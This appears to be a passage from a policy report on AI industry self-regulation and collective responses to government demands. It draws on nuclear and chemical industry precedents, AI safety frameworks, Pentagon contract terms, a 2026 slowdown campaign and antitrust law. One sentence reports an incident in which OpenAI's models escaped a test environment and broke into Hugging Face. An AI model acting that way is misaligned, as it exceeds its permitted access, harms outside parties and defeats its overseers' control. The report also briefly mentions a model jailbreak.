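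More companies accepted assessment later. The 2018/19 round covered 11, including European phone operators such as Vodafone, Orange and Telenor (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Tech & telecom companies make progress implementing the GNI Principles*). The 2021/22 round also covered 11, and BT and Ericsson were among the newcomers (Global Network Initiative's *2021/2022 Company Assessments*). Apple, Amazon and Twitter were in none of these rounds, so the rules never covered the whole industry. For the current round, the initiative has staggered the assessments and opened the review of companies to more of its members (Global Network Initiative's *GNI Releases 2024 Annual Report*).

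Two prominent members left because they doubted the checks. In October 2013 EFF resigned, saying it could no longer sign joint statements when the US government had blocked the companies from telling other members about surveillance. EFF didn't accuse the companies of lying, but it had lost confidence because the law prevented them from speaking freely, and better assessments could not have fixed that.

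The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights left the initiative in February 2016. It had joined on the understanding that the initiative would set common standards, enforce them and judge companies' compliance credibly and openly. In *NYU Center for Business and Human Rights resigns its membership*, the center's directors, Labowitz and Posner (2016), also complained that the initiative had too few staff, too little money and no shared vision. They thought it was admitting phone companies too early.

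The secrecy they disliked has some advantages. A company will probably tell an assessor more about a sensitive demand if nobody publishes the answer, and a government may punish a company that discloses too much. But the public then has to trust the board, and each outside group that resigns makes that harder. When EFF left, the companies lost some credibility but very little else.

### Nuclear operators inspect each other

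American nuclear operators built a much stricter system. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the utilities that ran nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the subject of Joseph Rees's 1994 study *Hostages of Each Other*. They did so because they believed that another serious accident at any plant could close all the others.

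The institute sends inspectors to every plant about every two years, along with experienced staff from other utilities. These visiting staff run reactors themselves, so a plant manager can't easily fool them. Each plant gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. The institute doesn't publish the grades, but it shows them to the industry's chief executives when they meet. An executive whose plant did badly then has to face the other executives, whose own businesses depend on that plant.

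A poor grade also costs a utility money, even if its plant never has an accident. The utilities insure their plants through a company they own together, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to the institute and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The owners have good reason to insist on this, since they share the cost of claims.

Shame and premiums were not always enough. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had slept in the control room. The institute then told the owner that its management needed a major change, and the owner's two most senior executives soon left. The peers' criticism carried more weight once the regulator had closed the plant.

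King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, noted that the institute had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant. They borrowed Rees's description of the regulator as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which the institute could call on if a member refused to improve. Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The regulator also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the institute.

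The utilities had another advantage that AI developers lack. Most sold electricity in areas where they had no competitors, at prices regulators set. A utility could admit its failings to another without losing customers, and could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant without helping a rival. If OpenAI sent engineers to inspect Anthropic, they would learn things that would help OpenAI compete against it.

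### Chemical companies grade themselves

The chemical industry suffered a similar loss of trust and chose a gentler remedy. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Except for those who lived within a few miles of a plant, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found that such codes emerge in industries that citizens and government see as unsafe or untrustworthy.

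In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the chemicals produced in the United States, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. It had ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, such as those for preventing pollution, preparing for emergencies and protecting workers. The codes specified what companies had to organise but did not set targets for the results. The pollution code, for instance, required ongoing reductions in waste but let each company choose how large.

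Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. Nobody was required to check the grades. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the codes, and one of its own board members described its approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. Antitrust rules were part of the reason, since they often limit the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

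Since 1987, US factories above a certain size have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996 to test the programme, and published their results in 2000. They covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The reports start before the programme did, so King and Lenox could see how members had behaved without it.

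They first had to make very different plants comparable. Because a pound of phosgene, a chemical weapon, is more dangerous than a pound of methanol, they divided each release by the smallest accidental spill of that chemical that a company must report. If that threshold is one pound for a dangerous poison and 5,000 pounds for a mild solvent, a pound of the poison counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the solvent.

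Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and product type would normally release in that year. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this expected amount, so a positive score meant it was dirtier than similar plants. They combined the scores of each company's plants and asked whether members' scores improved faster than non-members', allowing for differences such as size, starting performance and how well known the company was.

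In the main comparisons, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about saying that the programme had done harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped members to improve faster. Members had also started out dirtier than similar companies, which suggests that some had joined for protection.

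The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, and it improved faster after 1990. But that acceleration came from companies outside the programme, while members improved no faster than they had in the 1980s. One possible reason is that membership worked as a "smoke screen". Members could point to Responsible Care when critics complained, and the critics may have turned to companies that had not joined.

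The models behind this evidence explained only a small part of the differences in improvement. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier in 1990 and left them fewer easy improvements afterwards. The study also left out accidents, where the programme seems to have worked better. The economists Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated in 2013 that the programme had reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. Companies may have used only the advice that was in their own interest, since an explosion is expensive for the company that has it, while neighbours bear much of the harm from ordinary pollution.

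The association later stopped relying on self-grading. An industry representative said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that by October 2002 the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verify. In the trade press, Basta called the programme's later mandatory compliance and auditing "remarkable" compared with other industries' practices. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

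Outside certification makes it harder for a company to join without changing its practices. It doesn't guarantee cleaner plants, because a certifier can confirm that a company has a proper management system without measuring its emissions. The better evidence for outside checks comes from the nuclear industry, where inspectors looked at how people ran the reactors.

### When the enforcer is the opponent

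These norms held best where outsiders or peers could see who was complying, where there were few companies, where one company's failure damaged them all, and where a breach brought a penalty. The nuclear operators met all four conditions. The chemical companies had a shared reputation to protect, but there were many of them, they reported their own compliance, and they faced no real penalty for a breach. A norm about resisting a government would meet a different combination of these conditions.

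The AI industry's main advantage in forming norms is that only a handful of companies build frontier models, so each can keep track of what the others do without a large bureaucracy.

Compliance would be harder to see. Anyone can check whether a company has published a transparency report, but classified contracts and secret orders hide many of the concessions companies make to governments. A company might also accept the government's wording and claim that its safeguards protect the disputed limit, as OpenAI did in February 2026, and outsiders would struggle to decide whether it had broken the norm.

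Developers would share less of a reputation than they might expect. In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) observed that an industry often bears the costs of failing to regulate itself. After an AI disaster, the public might well blame every developer. But when one company gives in to a government, its rivals can look better by comparison. After OpenAI signed with the Pentagon, users moved the Claude app to the top of Apple's App Store. When customers punish a company this way, its competitors benefit, so they have less reason to persuade it to change its mind.

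Above all, the norm would lack a penalty for companies that break it. Operators listened to their institute partly because a federal regulator could close their plants, and the chemical industry feared stricter laws. A federal agency is unlikely to punish a developer for giving the Pentagon what it wanted. It is more likely to punish the companies that kept the norm, and it can require the opposite practice in its contracts. EFF's departure from the Global Network Initiative shows that the state can also weaken a norm without punishing anyone, by forbidding companies to discuss what they did.

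However, Congress, the courts and individual states can each oppose the executive. Some internet companies strengthened their response to ICE in 2026 partly because they expected a hostile Congress. A state attorney general can investigate a company for breaking a promise of notice, even if the company broke it to please a federal agency. These checks are slower and less certain than a regulator that can shut down a reactor. The possibility of a hearing two years later would probably not persuade a developer to keep a norm if it stood to lose billions of dollars by refusing the government.

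That makes a norm of disclosure or procedure much more likely to last than a norm of refusal. A company can fairly easily publish the number of demands it receives, insist on a written legal basis and tell the people affected, all while obeying the law. These practices would also have helped Anthropic's rivals somewhat in February 2026, when they could have asked the Pentagon to put its demands and legal authority in writing before any of them signed.

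## Which norms do AI developers share, and how firm are they?

Despite their public quarrels, AI developers agree on several safety measures. Most of the large ones publish a safety framework, a document listing the dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and the precautions it will take if it finds them. In the autumn of 2026, several of their leaders also backed slower development, outside evaluators and a common standards body. These measures all concern what the models might do, and the only widespread practice concerning what a government may demand is the "any lawful use" clause, which the Pentagon introduced.

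### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Its safety levels were loosely based on those that laboratories use for dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for instance, Anthropic promised to strengthen its safeguards before releasing the model, and to pause training if its precautions could not keep up with the model's abilities. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

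Governments then set a deadline for other developers. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and China's Zhipu, promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Four more companies joined later. By the end of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published a framework. xAI had only a draft by the Paris deadline and took six months to finish it, after saying it would need no more than three.

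California has made some of these norms law. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and gives them 72 hours to report an incident.

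These laws make it riskier for a company to ignore its framework, but they don't stop the company from changing it. Under SB 53, a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The fines are also small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue. The laws' main effect is probably to keep every large developer publishing a framework that outsiders can compare with its conduct.

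### How well companies kept their promises

The best-studied promises predate the Seoul ones. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, covering subjects such as outside testing, security and the labelling of AI-generated content. Nine more companies had joined by mid-2024. In the 2025 paper *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all sixteen companies using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only slightly above half.

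The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The average score was 17%, and eleven companies got zero. Some of them may have good security that they sensibly don't describe in public, so the scores partly measure secrecy. Outsiders would have the same difficulty checking whether a company had kept a promise about government demands.

In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so most companies could improve a good deal just by imitating each other. The scores cover only the documents, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

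Companies that break voluntary promises have usually faced some bad publicity and no other penalty. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and nothing further came of the accusation.

### Promises that depend on rivals

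Companies have also loosened their commitments openly, and competition is the reason they give most often.

Google's change is the most relevant to government threats. In 2018, after staff protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, the company pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika explained the removal by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. A year before Hegseth's ultimatum, Google had given up the published limits that most resembled Anthropic's.

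Two months later OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

On 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training on its own if its safety measures fell behind, and replaced it with regular public risk reports. There is no sign that the ultimatum and the policy change were connected. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that one company's unilateral commitment made little sense while its competitors raced ahead. Still, Anthropic kept two other promises that week, although its rivals were not matching those either.

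Kaplan describes an assurance game in plain language. OpenAI at least wrote its condition down, so everyone can see what would make it retreat. Anthropic's two red lines had no such condition, which made them more credible as principles but left the company more exposed when OpenAI signed.

### A norm from the buyer

Hegseth's January order gave officials 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. xAI and OpenAI had accepted versions of it by the end of February. Google reportedly did so in late April, in an agreement that opened its models to classified work for any lawful government purpose. According to press reports, the contract stated that neither side intended the models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.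 Hundreds of Google employees had asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to refuse all classified work.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to run AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The suppliers included OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft had reportedly backed Anthropic in court less than two months earlier.

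Civilian agencies may get similar terms. In March the General Services Administration proposed a clause for its AI contracts that would require suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose. A supplier's model could not refuse a task because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Industry groups objected to the draft. The clause would go further than OpenAI's Pentagon contract, which left the company in control of its safety systems.

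Of the practices that AI developers share, this one is probably the most strongly enforced. The Pentagon can see immediately when a supplier won't sign or a model refuses a task, and every supplier knows what happened to Anthropic. The clause began as a term of sale that the buyer insisted on. It becomes an industry norm as companies come to expect it of each other, so that the next supplier to ask for a written limit has to explain why it needs one when nobody else does.

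The government has sensible reasons to want standard terms, since officers can learn one set of rules instead of five and no supplier gets a privilege the others lack. Equal terms helped the buyers in Landeo and Spier's experiment, but those buyers all received the offer at the same time. Google and the later suppliers received theirs after two competitors had signed and a third had been blacklisted.

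### The campaign to slow down

Employees of frontier AI companies started the next attempt at coordination. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to help "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei signed it too, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026).

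On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He cited early signs that AI was improving itself, and an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He proposed that outside evaluators get nearly the same access as employees, that companies agree on common safety standards, and that governments help.

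His rivals answered within a weekend. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed the evaluators but warned against letting a few entities control AI. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reported that Hassabis, by then Google DeepMind's chairman, called the essay the "right path forward". Mark Zuckerberg distanced Meta from the calls for a slowdown, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

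Amodei had also asked for an antitrust waiver so that competitors could discuss joint limits (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). Altman thought the companies could start without one. The endorsements have since led to an antitrust suit.

These replies arrived within two days, whereas in February Anthropic waited for a joint refusal that never came. The companies' leaders can evidently create common knowledge quickly when they want to. But Altman and Musk gave up nothing by agreeing that everyone should slow down, and no official was offering a contract to whoever disagreed. An endorsement like this is comparable to a red line only when a company loses something by acting on it.

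Two companies have started to delay training. OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and in September it was reportedly holding back its largest planned training run. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by at least six weeks. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, he called that "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. These delays are real sacrifices, though each company made its decision independently and also had its own safety problems to fix.

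The evaluators matter because outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has slowed down. Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, employee-like access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators in November. The political scientist David Karpf doubts that this will restrain anyone. Amodei had compared such evaluators to bank examiners, and Karpf (2026) answered in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that examiners influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. He is right about penalties, and the history of nuclear inspections supports him. But an evaluator who can publish its findings gives a legislature or a competitor evidence to act on, which outsiders rarely had until this year.

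Musk has suggested that competitors review each other's models before release. This would resemble the nuclear operators' system of peer inspection, except that the reviewers would work for direct competitors.

The campaign would also give governments more power over developers. In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress to pass a law letting the government halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. A general law like this would not be a threat in this report's sense. But an official with the power to halt a model for safety reasons could hint at using it to get something else, as Vullo allegedly did with insurance rules.

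### A standards body that exists on paper

Hassabis published a more detailed plan in July, about a month after the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline. He proposed a body to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology. The labs would pay for it, the US government would back it, and independent experts would hold most of the seats on its board. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

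The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed Hassabis's plan within a day, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Amodei preferred a federal agency with statutory powers, like the one that certifies aircraft. Critics thought Hassabis's plan would still let Washington switch models off and would only make the process smoother. That might still be an improvement for developers, because the argument about Fable 5's jailbreak would have started weeks earlier, in front of people able to test it.

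Washington did not take up the plan. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight. They had wanted a federal role, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, gives the tentative name and three functions:

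- setting standards for testing models before release
- setting standards for reporting safety incidents
- certifying outside auditors

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies known to be behind the Authority. In September they were still considering candidates for chief executive, had not set out any enforcement powers, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. There was no good evidence by early December that it had started work, though some accounts describe it as already operating.

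The planned Authority is modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, but it would have less power over its members. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA by law, FINRA can fine or expel it, and a federal commission supervises FINRA. A developer could leave the Authority and go on selling its models. Unless large customers or insurers start asking for the Authority's certificate, it will have about as much power over its members as the chemical industry's association had in the 1990s.

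If officials in Washington again claimed that a model was unsafe, a test result from the Authority, a body outside their control, would help the developer more than its own assurances, though officials could ignore it. The Authority could help much less in a dispute over contract terms, like the one in February.

### The accord at the White House

The developers made their most formal joint promise on 29 September, five days after that report, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The company signatories were Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk for xAI, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

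Zuckerberg, who had not joined the call for a slowdown, drafted the accord. He and Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House, had discussed worries about AI regulation while seated together at a state dinner the week before (NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026)). Zuckerberg then took the idea to Huang and sent the other executives a draft. According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Huang and administration officials helped shape the text before the lunch at which the companies agreed to it. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, were at the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

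The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the short text. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cyber, biological and chemical threats
2. an internal team that checks those controls
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
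4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method. A company can therefore pick an easy auditor. The accord also has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it.

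On 3 December officials met the six companies and agreed some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will "aim" for its board committee to have held the first review. Anyone will be able to see in January whether a company has named an auditor, but it will be much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

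How the companies reached the accord is more relevant to government threats than what it contains. Six rivals, including the one most opposed to a slowdown, agreed on a common text in about a week, before they met the President. Amodei signed four days after an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's case against his company. So these companies can take a joint position with the government despite their rivalry and an open lawsuit. In this case, though, the administration wanted them to sign, and they promised things that most of them were already doing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility thanks to Trump.

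The accord could also become a way for the government to pressure companies. According to the White House, the companies at the December meeting joined officials in repeating "the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate, widespread threat. That assessment may well be correct, but a company that meets officials as part of a group can find it awkward to be the only one that won't endorse a statement.

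### What the existing bodies commit their members to

| Norm or body | Who started it | Who can see a breach | What a breach costs | Terms on government demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | Anthropic, then governments at Seoul | Anyone, if a company publishes nothing; mostly insiders, if it ignores its own text | Bad publicity, and up to $1 million per violation in California | None |
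| "Any lawful use" clause | The Pentagon | The Pentagon | The contract, and perhaps exclusion from others | The supplier accepts every lawful use |
| Slower development | Staff and Amodei | Evaluators inside the company | Reputation | None, though Amodei wants a legal power to halt models |
| Standards Authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Presumably its auditors | Undecided | None announced |
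| White House accord | Zuckerberg, with Huang and officials | Auditors and board committees | Reputation, and perhaps White House favour | None |
| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI | Other members | At most, membership | None |

None of these commits its members to a common response. The Frontier Model Forum is the most natural place for one, since Amazon and Meta have joined the four founders and its members already work together on technical problems such as rating jailbreaks. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. They could add government demands to that list, which would give them disclosure, the weakest form of common response, without building anything new. But xAI, the first company reported to have accepted the Pentagon's terms, was still outside the forum this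 summer, so the agreement would not cover the company most likely to defect.

The Global Network Initiative's written rules are a closer match because they cover government demands, but they allow one member to comply while another refuses.

British institutions have also offered to bring the companies together. In October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to work with developers on shared technical practices, and stated that the institute did not wish to impose requirements. On 4 December King Charles launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, with executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attending. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", according to The National's *King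 Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Both efforts are about the safety of the technology, and neither commits the six companies to support one another if Washington threatens one of them.

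## Would it be legal for rivals to agree on a response?

American AI developers can jointly lobby, sue and complain about a government with little legal risk. But if they agree to refuse the same contract, they probably break antitrust law, even when the customer is a government and their reasons are good. Much depends on whether they agreed on the decision or each reached it separately.

### Agreement and coincidence

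Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". A signed contract, a phone call or a nod can count as an agreement if it commits the companies to a common plan. A company acting alone can't violate Section 1 and may normally refuse any customer it likes.

Courts judge agreements in two main ways. A few kinds, such as fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up customers, are illegal per se, or automatically. Whoever brings the case only has to prove the agreement existed, and the companies can't defend themselves by showing it was harmless. For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against any benefits to it. A group boycott, in which competitors agree not to deal with someone, can fall under either test.

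Anyone injured by an illegal agreement can sue for three times the damage. The Justice Department can also prosecute, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual, though it usually reserves criminal charges for agreements that are automatically illegal.

In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers complained that the big regional phone companies had all stayed out of each other's territories, and inferred that they must have agreed to do so. The Supreme Court threw the case out because each company had its own reasons not to enter the others' territories. Plaintiffs need facts that make an agreement plausible, and parallel conduct that each company might have chosen independently isn't enough.

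Courts still disagree about how much more plaintiffs need. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) compares two cases about casino hotels that used shared pricing software. An appeals court revived the Atlantic City case in July, partly because the hotels had allegedly acted in ways that made no sense for any of them alone. A different appeals court had dismissed a similar case about Las Vegas in 2025. That court's rulings bind federal judges in California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters.

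The Atlantic City reasoning would be a problem for companies in an assurance game. A developer that turns down a profitable contract only because it expects its rivals to do the same is acting against its independent interest, and plaintiffs look for such conduct as evidence of an agreement. In 1939 the Supreme Court inferred an agreement among film distributors after a cinema chain sent them all the same letter, which named every recipient. Each distributor knew that the plan would work only if the others joined. If OpenAI and Google had refused the Pentagon's terms after their employees' open letter in February 2026, a plaintiff could have made the same argument against them.

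### The lawyers who stopped working for Washington

The closest precedent for a joint refusal to work for a government involves criminal defence lawyers. In the early 1980s, the District of Columbia paid private lawyers $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it to defend people who could not afford a lawyer. More than 1,200 lawyers had registered for this work, but only about 100 did it regularly, according to Quimbee's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*.

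After lobbying failed, the regulars organised a boycott. In a petition quoted in a government brief (U.S. Department of Justice, 1988), they agreed to "cease accepting new appointments" unless they got a substantial pay increase. One of their leaders also wrote to 40 law firms that had offered to do unpaid work, urging them not to take the cases if a boycott began. This was very close to asking the firms for a pledge not to replace the boycotters.

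The boycott started on 6 September 1983 and quickly disrupted the criminal courts. Within two weeks, the city offered to support an immediate rise to $35 an hour and later increases. The lawyers accepted on 19 September, according to LexPlug's *Federal Trade Commission v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association Case Brief*. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, then brought a case against their association. The FTC's own administrative judge recommended dismissing it because the boycott had done no net harm, but the commission overruled him.

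The lawyers' brief to the U.S. Supreme Court, reproduced in Applied Antitrust (1989), called their action a "legislative petitioning boycott" meant partly to protect poor defendants' constitutional rights. In *FTC v. Superior Ct. TLA* (1990), the Court held that the boycott was a naked restraint of price and output, and so illegal per se. Justice John Paul Stevens was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that defendants got better lawyers afterwards, but this did not change the outcome.

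The Court gave three answers to the claim that the boycott was political. First, the lawyers had an economic motive, because they wanted higher pay. Second, every boycott expresses a message, so an exception for expressive boycotts would cover all of them. Third, the lawyers were trying to get a law passed, but they restrained trade to do it. The Constitution protects people who ask for legislation, but it doesn't protect everything they do to pressure legislators.

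AI developers refusing a surveillance contract could answer the first point, because they would be giving up money, but the other two would still apply. Three justices disagreed with part of the ruling and thought the lawyers' expression deserved more weight. One of them, Harry Blackmun, added that the city could have ended the boycott at any time by ordering members of its bar to take the cases. The federal government might claim a similar power over AI developers under the Defense Production Act, but the majority did not accept that the city's power excused the boycott.

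### Boycotts and petitions that the Constitution protects

Eight years earlier, Stevens had written the leading opinion in favour of a political boycott. Black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began boycotting white merchants in 1966 to demand desegregation, black police officers and other changes. The merchants sued, and the state courts held the boycotters liable for more than $1 million. In *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court said that joint action can be an unlawful conspiracy or a constitutionally protected assembly, and ruled that the peaceful parts of this boycott were protected.

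No court has clearly extended the protection for political boycotts to competitors who withhold their own product. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co* is too broad when it claims that the Court has been careful to exempt economic boycotts with a political purpose from antitrust law. The Mississippi boycotters in that case were customers seeking equal rights, and they did not compete with the merchants or with each other. In 1980 an appeals court similarly protected the National Organization for Women's campaign to keep conventions out of states that had not ratified the Equal Rights Amendment.

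A purely political motive may not protect companies either. When American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo after the invasion of Afghanistan, they had nothing to gain financially, but in 1982 the Supreme Court unanimously found their boycott illegal. The Court was applying labour law, so the case doesn't settle the antitrust question, but it is an awkward precedent for companies whose defence would be that they had no financial motive.

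Petitioning has much firmer protection. The *Noerr* case of 1961 concerned railways that had run a misleading publicity campaign for laws that would hurt truckers. The Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly ask a government for legislation, even if their aim is to damage a rival. Later rulings extended this protection to petitions to agencies and courts, except where the petition is a sham meant to harass someone. Lawyers are less sure how far the protection goes when the government is a buyer. In 1970 one appeals court denied protection to a company that had lobbied public bodies to write its swimming pool equipment into their specifications, but other courts have rejected that exception.

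### Why safety is a weak defence

Developers would probably argue that they had refused because the use was dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers made a similar argument in the 1970s to defend an ethics rule that stopped its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It said competitive bidding would lead to cheap work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. Under the rule of reason, courts consider whether an agreement helps or harms competition, and it is up to Congress to make exceptions for fields where competition itself is dangerous.

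A less famous case from 1986 is even closer to a shared red line. Dentists in Indiana agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurers, who wanted to use them to check whether treatment was necessary. The dentists said insurers would make bad medical decisions from X-rays alone. The Supreme Court did not treat the agreement as automatically illegal, but still condemned it because competitors had jointly withheld something their customers wanted. The arguments look much the same if AI developers jointly refuse to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of their models.

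Some experts think the law allows more than this. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and count as ancillary restraints, the limits that a legitimate joint project needs in order to work. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought that AI companies had hurt themselves by announcing a slowdown instead of joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reported both views.

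Lawrence's argument works best for a risk that could destroy the market, such as a model that escapes control. It is harder to apply to the surveillance of Americans, which wrongs citizens but doesn't threaten the AI business. Anthropic's red line on autonomous weapons would therefore be easier to defend than its other one, on surveillance, because Amodei justified the weapons line by saying that current models are unreliable.

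In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), antitrust experts considered whether competitors may agree to slow their releases for safety. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that the engineers' case may bar courts from accepting any loss of competition for the sake of safety, and another warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

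### How the law treats each kind of response

| Response | Legal outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each company states its own position | Safe | Nobody has agreed to anything |
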